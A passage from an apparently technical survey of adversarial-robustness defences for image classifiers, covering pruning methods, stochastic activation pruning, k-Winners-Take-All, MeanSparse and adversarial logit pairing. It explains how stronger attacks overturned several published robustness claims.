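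Large logits can also arise unintentionally. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that training can correct a misclassified adversarial example by changing either the direction or the size of the network's weights, and that weights which keep growing make the gradient vanish. A tester should therefore check the scale of the logits even when the defence doesn't deliberately enlarge them. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) revives deliberate scaling with a random multiplier, but only to disrupt query attacks that rely on the model's scores.

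## Does removing weights make a network more robust?

Unlike logit scaling, pruning and retraining might really make a network harder to fool. Researchers have claimed both that pruning an ordinary network makes it more robust and that pruning can make an adversarially trained network much smaller while preserving its robustness. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

### Why pruning might help or hurt

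The effect of an L∞ attack on a linear classifier grows with the sum of the absolute weights, so removing weights reduces it. But removing a weight also changes the classifier's score, so the result depends on which weights are removed. The four-pixel classifier described earlier had weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 and a score of 0.08, which the attack lowered by 0.14 at ε = 0.1. Removing the weight −0.3 cuts the attack's effect to 0.11 and raises the score to 0.20, so the attack fails. Engineers usually remove the weight with the smallest absolute value, here 0.2. That cuts the attack's effect to 0.12 but lowers the score to −0.02, so the classifier is wrong even without an attack.

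Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, extended the argument to deep networks. They used the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the predicted class's lead over another class can change near an image. If the lead is 3 and the constant is 10, no change to the image smaller than 0.3 can erase the lead. Halving the constant to 5 raises that threshold to 0.6. They proved that an upper bound on the expected constant falls as the share of removed weights rises. But the proof applies to removing weights at random and leaving the others unchanged, whereas engineers remove small weights and retrain the rest. It also doesn't cover how pruning affects the lead.

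*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion by holding the sum of a layer's squared weights fixed. Suppose a layer stretches its input by a factor of 1 in each of four perpendicular directions. A layer with the same sum could instead stretch one direction by 2 and ignore the other three. The second layer is easier to compress, but it doubles any perturbation along its one active direction. In experiments that mostly used the APGD attack, networks trained to be compressible in this way lost robust accuracy, even with adversarial training. The analysis mainly concerns structured compression, which removes whole neurons or filters or simplifies a whole layer, rather than the removal of scattered weights.

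The two analyses are compatible because they hold different things constant. Deleting weights shrinks a layer, but retraining lets the remaining weights grow, so theory alone is not enough to predict how robust a real pruned network will be.

Pruning also removes capacity that a robust network may need. A robust network has to give the same label to every permitted alteration of an image, which requires a more complicated decision boundary than labelling the image alone. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, say that robustness needs a significantly larger network than ordinary accuracy does. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, tested this by training small networks from scratch with some connections missing. With 75% of the weights missing, an ordinary network kept 92% of the full network's accuracy, but an adversarially trained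 one kept only 74% of its robust accuracy.

### Tests on ordinary networks

Guo and colleagues took two small networks trained on MNIST and two deeper ones trained on CIFAR-10, and repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Robustness rose with sparsity (the share of weights removed) up to a threshold, then dropped sharply, sometimes before ordinary accuracy did.

Exact figures are available for a related test, which penalised large weights during training so that more neurons stayed inactive. In one MNIST network, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of inactive neurons went from 45% to 76%. With 95% of neurons inactive, accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%, although accuracy on unaltered images was still 98%. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, so sparsity may not explain the gain.

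Heavily pruned networks gave mixed results. Guo and colleagues also tested a version of the same network that two of them had helped to prune by 98% in earlier work. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.2%, against 26.6% for the dense (unpruned) original. But DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary by repeatedly treating the network as linear, needed a smaller average change to fool the pruned network than the original (1.11 against 1.39 in the L2 norm).

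The study used FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The two L∞ attacks, both versions of FGSM, took only one gradient step each, and the study did not use PGD. The reported gains may therefore show only that a weak attack had more trouble finding adversarial examples for pruned networks.

By contrast, Wang, Ding and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (2018) that pruned networks kept their accuracy but became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues mention the conflicting findings without explaining them, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published their paper, objected to this. The reviewer also thought the sudden drop past the threshold cast doubt on the proof.

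Recent work still makes this claim. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights removed are "substantially more robust" than dense ones on two image collections, and suggests that pruning smooths the loss. Its evidence comes from FGSM and PGD, which is better than FGSM alone, but a stronger attack might still remove the difference.

### HYDRA: pruning with robustness as the objective

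In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the four researchers behind HYDRA had found that most existing ways of making networks compact failed to preserve robustness. HYDRA therefore chooses the weights to remove by their effect on the loss under attack. If θ is the list of trained weights and m is a mask of zeros and ones, it looks for

minimise over m: E[L(x′, s; θ ⊙ m)], with at most k ones in m

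Here ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, and x′ is an adversarial example that PGD computes against the masked network. Trying every mask is impossible, so HYDRA gives each weight an adjustable importance score:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Set each weight's initial score in proportion to the weight itself.
3. Keep the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value and treat the rest as zero.
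4. Compute adversarial examples against this reduced network, and adjust all the scores to lower its loss. The weights themselves stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20 passes through the training data, then make the mask permanent.
6. Fine-tune the surviving weights with adversarial training.

The selection in step 3 has no useful derivative, because a small change in a score usually doesn't change which weights are selected. HYDRA therefore computes the gradient as if the selection passed the scores through unchanged, much as BPDA does when attacking a defence. HYDRA updates every score, so a weight removed early can return.

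Robust accuracy depends heavily on the starting scores. At 90% sparsity, Sehwag and colleagues measured about 45% with random scores, slightly below that of a sparse network trained from scratch, and 49.5% with the scores from step 2.

This table gives their results for VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. All figures are percentages.

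| Weights removed | Accuracy on unaltered images, HYDRA | Robust accuracy, HYDRA | Robust accuracy, smallest weights removed | Robust accuracy, sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7 | 51.9 | 51.9 | – |
| 90 | 80.5 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 45.6 |
| 95 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| 99 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 24.6 |

HYDRA's advantage over simpler pruning grows with sparsity, but its pruned networks are still less robust than the dense network at every sparsity level in the table. Under AutoAttack, the dense network's accuracy was 48.3% and the 95% sparse network's was 44.8%. Both are below the PGD figures by similar amounts, so pruning does not seem to have masked the gradients. Pruning reduced robustness more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity.

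### Re-testing the published rankings

Many similar methods exist, and their designers tested them on different networks with different attacks. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 of them and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. They then ran the code available for eleven methods and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The next table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for some of these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, another standard network.

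| Method | Dense network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP (learned scores, with a learned sparsity for each layer) | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| RADMM (pushes weights towards zero, then removes the smallest) | 44.42 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| FlyingBird (removes and restores weights during training) | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
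| Smallest weights removed, same share in each layer | – | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Smallest weights removed, share varies by layer | – | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |

The new figures were between 1.7 and 6.4 percentage points below those in the original papers, and some methods changed rank. At 90% sparsity, the original papers reported 50.97% for FlyingBird, 49.30% for TwinRep and 49.09% for RobustBird. RADMM's paper reported 47.00% at a slightly higher sparsity. In the re-test, FlyingBird stayed first with 46.49%, but RADMM came second with 43.68%, ahead of RobustBird (43.35%) and TwinRep (42.93%). Piras and colleagues say the original figures were higher because the earlier tests relied on PGD. But they also retrained the networks and could not always match the original sparsity, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

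HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Both adjust how much they remove from each layer. This appears to matter, because varying the share by layer improved simple pruning by almost seven points at 99% sparsity (last two rows of the table) and put it ahead of several more complicated methods. The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. FlyingBird was usually the most robust of the three leading methods only near 8/255, while HARP did better at smaller budgets and HYDRA at larger ones.

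Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *S2AP* to improve the choice of which weights to keep. When two weights have scores close to the cut-off, a tiny change can swap which one survives. S2AP therefore shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most raises the adversarial loss, computes the update there, and then removes the shift. This favours masks that still work when the scores move a little. With HARP on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, S2AP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.47% to 50.34%.

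That is a point above the dense network's 49.36%, but it does not show that pruning added robustness. The pruned network had extra training after pruning, including a technique that perturbs the weights to make the solution more stable, and the dense network did not. On ImageNet, pruning clearly reduced robustness even with S2AP, from 36.82% for the dense network to 34.60% at 80% sparsity and 25.61% at 90%.

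The new runs also show how uncertain the rankings are. Unmodified HARP at 90% sparsity scored 49.47% here and 45.40% in the 2024 benchmark, although both runs started from dense networks with almost the same robust accuracy. That four-point gap is larger than most differences between the leading methods.

### Can the choice of weights create robustness?

In one sense, pruning does create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA's scores to remove half the weights from an ordinarily trained VGG-16 that had 0% robust accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the remaining network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD.

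The robust scratch tickets method searches for a robust sub-network among random, untrained weights. The 2025 S2AP paper measured 34.90% accuracy for this method under AutoAttack with 95% of a ResNet-18's weights removed, but only 12.06% with VGG-16, where guessing would give about 10%. The 2024 benchmark had found 16.76% for the same method on ResNet-18 and reported that it could not reproduce the original results.

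Both searches adjust the scores to lower the loss on adversarial examples. They are a form of adversarial training that learns which weights to keep instead of what values to give them. VGG-16 has about 15 million weights, so HYDRA adjusts about 15 million scores. The result is not evidence that sparsity itself protects a network, and it gives no reason to expect pruning without adversarial examples to make one robust.

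### Attacks that transfer from the dense network

Companies often publish a large model and run a pruned version on phones or other small devices. An attacker who can download the original may be able to attack the pruned version without its weights. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to study whether attacks transfer between the two. According to the survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), there was only one known study of the question. The survey reports that adversarial examples transferred between compressed and uncompressed networks, and that heavier compression made transfer only marginally harder.

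Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, computed adversarial images on ordinary dense networks and tested them on versions with 10% to 50% of the filters removed. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with APGD, the dense ResNet-50 was 4.9% accurate and the half-pruned version 6.5%. For VGG-19, the figures were 4.4% and 4.1%. A few pruned networks did better, but none was close to robust. Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness, but these networks had almost no robustness before pruning.

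Transfer is less reliable for some attacks. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found limited transfer between pruned and full networks for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Transfer was also low in the grey-box test described earlier, which used the smallest changes that fooled the dense network. An attack that uses the whole perturbation budget, as APGD does, is more likely to fool the pruned network too.

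## Dropping activations at run time

Weight pruning removes the same weights for every image. Related defences keep all the weights but change the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a particular image. Stochastic activation pruning drops activations at random, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest in each layer, and MeanSparse removes small variations around an average. All three make gradients less useful to an attacker, but later attacks got around this and removed the robustness that each had seemed to add.

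### How stochastic activation pruning works

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a defence that works on an already trained network without further training. Each time a layer computes its activations h₁ to hₘ, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) takes four steps:

1. Turn the size of each activation into a probability, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|).
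2. Draw r times from the layer's activations with these probabilities. The same activation can come up more than once.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each surviving activation by its retention probability qⱼ, the chance that it would survive.

A single draw misses activation j with probability 1 − pⱼ, and all r draws miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The retention probability is therefore

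qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

Take a layer with activations 6, 3 and 1, and let r = 3.

| Activation | Probability per draw, p | Retention probability, q | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.936 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.657 | 4.57 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 3.69 |

If the three draws pick 6, 6 and 1, the layer passes on 6.41, 0 and 3.69. On a second run with the same image, the draws might pick 6, 3 and 3, and the layer would pass on 6.41, 4.57 and 0. The division in step 4 keeps each activation's average equal to its original value. For example, the smallest activation survives 27.1% of the time with a value of 3.69, which averages to 1. This holds for each layer separately but not exactly for the whole network, because later layers are not linear. The defence therefore runs the network several times on each image and averages the outputs. This averaging mattered a great deal in the dispute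 over whether the defence works.

More draws make the defence milder, because it drops fewer activations and rescales the rest by less. Dhillon and colleagues mostly set r equal to the number of activations in the layer, as in the example.

SAP resembles dropout, a training technique that removes activations at random with equal probability. Because SAP mostly removes small activations, it does less damage than dropout to a network that was trained with all its activations.

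Dhillon and colleagues use game theory to justify randomness. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally to choose at random among several moves. But this is no reason to think that SAP's particular way of choosing is good. An attacker can also succeed without predicting the random choices, by finding a change to the image that works for most of them.

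### The original tests of SAP

The main tests used a 20-layer network that was 89.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. SAP lowered this to 83.3%. The next table gives the percentage accuracy under an iterative attack similar to PGD. The last column is for a transfer attack from the original network.

| L∞ budget | Original network, attacked directly | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, images from the original network |
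|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

SAP appears to lose only 6.6 points of accuracy when attacked directly at 4/255, leaving it at 76.7%. But the transfer attack lowered accuracy far more, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues explained the difference by saying that gradients computed through SAP are noisier and take much more computation. That is a good explanation, but it also means that the 76.7% figure is weak evidence of the defence's robustness.

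The direct attack was weak in other ways too. It took one step for each 1/255 of the budget, so only four steps at the largest budget in the table, and averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step. In a separate test with FGSM, averaging over more runs lowered SAP's accuracy further. Computing time was an obstacle, since a single gradient computation for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, and averaging over 1,000 runs took about six hours.

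Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights or activations, scaling them at random, and removing weights at random, but none of these matched SAP. Permanently removing the smallest weights without retraining didn't help either. The researchers left open why SAP worked when other kinds of randomness did not. SAP may merely have made the gradient harder to estimate.

They also reported that SAP adds to the benefit of adversarial training. A network trained on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples with changes of up to 2/255 was 75.0% accurate on unaltered images and 67.5% accurate at a budget of 4/255. Adding SAP made little difference at small budgets but raised accuracy by 7.8 points at 16/255 and 7.9 at 32/255.

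### A faulty break and its correction

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked SAP in their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. They averaged gradients over several random runs, as in EOT, and concluded that SAP did not make a network more robust.

Two years later, Dhillon, the lead designer of SAP, and Carlini, one of its attackers, reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that this test had been wrong. They traced the mistake to Carlini's re-implementation of the defence, which ran the network once per image instead of averaging the outputs of several runs. A single run is noisier, so the re-implemented network was less accurate. Carlini had doubled the number of draws in each layer to get back to the reported 83% accuracy on unaltered images.

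As a result, the network dropped far fewer activations than SAP should. In the example above, taking six draws instead of three raises the retention probabilities from 0.936, 0.657 and 0.271 to 0.996, 0.882 and 0.469. The attack had therefore beaten a much milder defence than SAP.

Dhillon and Carlini restored the original number of draws and averaged the outputs of 100 runs. The old attack then failed, and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had reported. Even after more than 10,000 iterations, fewer than half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at ε = 0.031.

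They then looked for signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network produced the attacker's chosen label on the defended one 70% of the time. This transfer attack was simpler than the direct attack but did much better, as the transfer test in the original paper also had. Gradients from the undefended network were evidently a good guide to attacking the defended one, which suggested a way to repair the direct attack.

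The repaired attack applies BPDA, with the undefended network as the smooth stand-in:

1. Run the image through the network with SAP switched on, so that the loss is that of the real defence.
2. Compute the gradient backwards as if no layer had dropped or rescaled anything.
3. Use this gradient to change the image, and repeat.

This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at the same budget.

The example suggests why the stand-in works so well. If the attacker treats the retention probabilities as fixed and computes the gradient through SAP itself, the backward pass multiplies the gradient at the smallest activation by 3.69 in 27.1% of runs and by zero in the rest. The multiplier averages 1, but it is far from 1 in any single run, and such errors build up over many layers. BPDA always uses a multiplier of 1, so it gets each layer's average without sampling. However, Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA's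 gradients are wrong by design and that careless use often weakens an attack.

The 2018 conclusion was therefore right about SAP on its own, even though the experiment behind it was flawed. The erratum does not test SAP combined with adversarial training, so the extra 7.8 points reported at 16/255 remain unconfirmed. Dhillon and Carlini say that needing a different number of draws should have alerted Carlini to the mistake. They found it only because the code for both papers was public.

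### k-Winners-Take-All

SAP's gradients are noisy because the defence is random. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) wanted to spoil the gradient without randomness. Their stated aim was to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

Most image networks pass each layer's outputs through an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the others to zero. The designers fix the share γ of outputs to keep, so a layer with 1,000 outputs and γ = 0.1 keeps 100.

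The rule makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer outputs 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k = 2. The first two values survive. Now a tiny change to the image lowers the second value to 2.99, so the third takes its place. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the second value by 2 and the third by −2, and ignores the others, its total changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.02 − 6.00 = 0.02 | 5.98 − 6.00 = −0.02 |
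| k-WTA | 6.02 − 0 = 6.02 | 0 − 6.00 = −6.00 |

With ReLU the neuron's total barely changes, while with k-WTA it falls by about 12. The gradient before this jump doesn't reflect it, because the gradient describes only what happens while k-WTA keeps the same values. A jump in one layer can also change which values k-WTA keeps in later layers.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random initial weights, even a small change to the image, other than a uniform change in brightness, very probably changes which values survive. The attacker's loss surface is therefore broken into many small, disconnected pieces. Training remains possible because a small change to the weights alters the surviving values for only a few training images at a time, so the total loss changes fairly smoothly.

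"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" expected BPDA to fail. The paper reported no known smooth function that would imitate the whole network, and argued that even if one existed for a single k-WTA layer, the approximation errors would build up quickly over many layers.

The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, with γ = 0.1. Their reported robust accuracy is the lowest under any attack they tried. The last column gives the accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues measured at ε = 8/255, almost the same budget. All figures are percentages.

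| Training | Activation function | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, as first reported | Robust accuracy, later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | – |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Tramèr and colleagues report the 50.7% figure as 50.0%. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains with two other forms of adversarial training, and concluded that k-WTA improves robustness whatever the training method.

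### How averaging broke k-WTA

Masked gradients can leave a network open to attacks that do not use its gradients, so Xiao and colleagues tested for this weakness with transfer attacks. They computed adversarial images on a VGG-19 network and on a separately trained copy of the target. They called transfer from the copy the strongest black-box attack (one without access to the target's weights). Direct attacks succeeded more often than either transfer attack, so they saw no sign of the weakness.

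But two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start training from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. The test needed a query attack on the target itself. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly criticises Xiao and colleagues for not considering an attacker who has the training data and can also query the network.

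The direct attacks were also flawed. They ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without random restarts. Two of them, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for small changes in the L2 norm, although the budget was in L∞. Accuracy under these two should therefore have been much higher than under PGD, but it was often only a few points higher.

Tramèr and colleagues started by running PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the correct class's lead over its nearest rival while moving in a random direction away from an image. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped to a different level, and stayed roughly constant again, within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was accurate on each short stretch but gave no information about the next one.

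Their final attack ignores the detail and looks for the overall trend. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw 10,000 random noise patterns δ, with a standard deviation of 8/255 for each pixel value.
2. Add each pattern to the image to make one copy, and subtract it to make another, for 20,000 copies in total.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at every copy.
4. Average the gradients and move the image in the resulting direction.

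In symbols, apart from a constant factor, the direction is

g(x) = Σ [∇L(x + δ, s) + ∇L(x − δ, s)], summed over the noise patterns

This resembles EOT, but here the attacker supplies the randomness. The gradient from any one copy is unreliable, but the errors of thousands of gradients largely cancel, leaving the direction in which the loss tends to rise nearby. The attack took 100 steps, or two million gradient computations per image. That is a lot of computation, but claims of white-box robustness are not usually limited to attackers with little computing power.

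The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. This showed that Xiao and colleagues were wrong to claim that gradient estimates would fail. They had also ruled out a smooth approximation, but the attack did not use one, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether one exists.

A separate test shows that an attacker can also succeed without using gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a k-WTA network with a different architecture, DenseNet-121, at 79.28% accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%. One run of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack already includes Square Attack, so much of the difference probably comes from the restarts.

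### Why k-WTA spoiled adversarial training

The result for the adversarially trained network is more striking, because replacing ReLU with k-WTA removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives. With ReLU, the same design kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but probably not close to zero, because other adversarially trained networks have kept much of their robustness under AutoAttack.

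Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds the network's adversarial examples. With k-WTA, PGD follows gradients that soon become irrelevant, so many of the images it produces are not much harder to classify than the originals. The network learns to label these images correctly but is never corrected on the ones that would fool it. The same kind of attack then fails again during testing, which makes the network look robust.

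Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jagged surface may itself do harm, because large swings in the logits could create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently correct. They did not test how much this contributes. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training too.

### MeanSparse

A defence can avoid disrupting adversarial training if it is added afterwards. *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, adds an operation after the activation functions of a network that has already been adversarially trained. The idea is that small variations of an activation around its average matter little for ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

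For each channel (a group of activations that detect the same pattern at different places in the image), the method measures the mean μ and the standard deviation over the training images. It then sets a threshold T, a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and changes each activation a as follows:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and otherwise a

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3. Activations of 2.1, 1.8 and 3.0 differ from the mean by 0.1, −0.2 and 1.0. The first two differences are smaller in size than the threshold, so they are set to zero, and the activations become 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. When the threshold is large enough, most of the differences become zero, and the "sparsity" in the method's name refers to this.

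If an attacker raises the first activation from 2.1 to 2.25, the output stays at 2.0. Raising it to 2.35 makes the output jump to 2.35. The operation therefore blocks small changes but magnifies those that cross the threshold. It also makes the gradient zero for every activation within the threshold, so an attacker who relies on the gradient cannot tell that a slightly larger change would get through.

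Amini and colleagues say that reducing the variations strongly weakens adversarial perturbations, and they present the method as a simple way to make a trained network more robust. The AutoAttack results on RobustBench seem to support them. Adding MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by one to about two percentage points on some of the most robust networks listed there, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

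But RobustBench also lists a stronger test, which removed these gains. The test used both versions of APGD with BPDA, to let the gradient pass through the operation. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255. For each network without MeanSparse, it gives the lowest figure that RobustBench lists.

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
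|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, the network with MeanSparse did slightly worse than the same network without it. The comparison seems fair, because BPDA makes no difference to a network that lacks the operation, and AutoAttack already runs APGD against such a network. On CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), RobustBench also lists a result for another attack, MALT, against the network without MeanSparse, which lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points.

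Two of the three losses are small. On the WideResNet-94-16, the difference of 0.61 points is 61 of the 10,000 test images. The jump at the threshold could explain why MeanSparse did some harm, but these results do not establish the cause. AutoAttack missed the problem even though it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Square Attack was evidently too weak against these networks to make up for the less effective gradient attacks.

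MeanSparse did far less damage than k-WTA because it was added to networks that had already finished adversarial training. Nearly all the remaining robustness came from that training.

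## Pairing, correcting and testing logits

Logit scaling only rescales the logits of a trained network, so it changes no labels. Other defences that use logits could in principle do more. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. Logit correction and a statistical test called "The Odds are Odd" leave the network unchanged and check its logits for traces of an attack.

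### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an adversarial image the right label, but not that the image resembles the particular one it came from. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to teach this too by adding a penalty to the training loss:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖², summed over the m images in a batch

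Here J is the usual loss on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images, z(x) is the list of logits for an image, x′ is its adversarial version and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an image has logits 4, 1 and 0 and its adversarial version has 1, 3 and 0, the squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13. (TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training, also penalises differences between the two outputs.)

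Their main claim was that robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9% at ε = 16/255. The attacks were targeted, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network confuse two similar breeds of dog. The 1.5% came from an earlier defence by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio. Kannan and colleagues' own adversarially trained network scored 3.9% without pairing, so pairing added 24 points. On MNIST and a dataset of house numbers, pairing added only about three points. The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps, which is few for a network whose training might have made the gradient less useful to an attacker.

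Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the same threat model, a white-box targeted attack with a budget of 16/255. In the test code that Kannan and colleagues had published, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network give the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack needed more steps against this network than against an ordinary one, but at this budget both ended up with roughly 0% accuracy.

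The comparison with 27.9% is not exact. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. The released network was also trained to classify only unaltered images, with adversarial images used only in the pairing penalty, whereas the paper mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training. The 0.6% is therefore not a direct measurement of the network behind the claim, but it does show that a ten-step attack was too weak to support the claim.

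Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training method. Adversarial training is meant to lower the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Kannan and colleagues computed part of the loss on unaltered images, and they used adversarial examples aimed at one chosen wrong class, so these were not necessarily the worst versions.

### Bumpy loss surfaces and many restarts

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly. Both worked best with random noise added to the training images. Logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

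Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the loss around individual images and found that all these methods could produce a surface with many local peaks. PGD climbs to a nearby peak and stops, even if a higher peak elsewhere within the perturbation budget would change the label. For some images, only a few of 10,000 random starting points led to a high enough loss.

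They therefore tried many step sizes and step counts, then restarted the attack many times. They counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The default attack is a single run of 40 steps on MNIST or 10 on CIFAR-10. The strong attack is 10,000 runs of 200 steps on MNIST and 100 runs of 400 steps on CIFAR-10.

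| Training | MNIST, default attack | MNIST, strong attack | CIFAR-10, default attack | CIFAR-10, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial pairing, classification loss on unaltered images only | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training on half the images | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same, with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
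| Adversarial training on all images | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| The same, with adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Clean pairing and squeezing gave almost no real robustness. Adversarial pairing did better, as expected of a method that computes adversarial examples during training. It helped when half the training images were adversarial, but not when all of them were. Results were similar on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where pairing raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% with half the training images adversarial and from 16.3% to 16.5% with all of them adversarial. Perhaps pairing mostly makes up for the unaltered half of the training data. Each figure comes from only 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be chance, and Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the larger gains are real.

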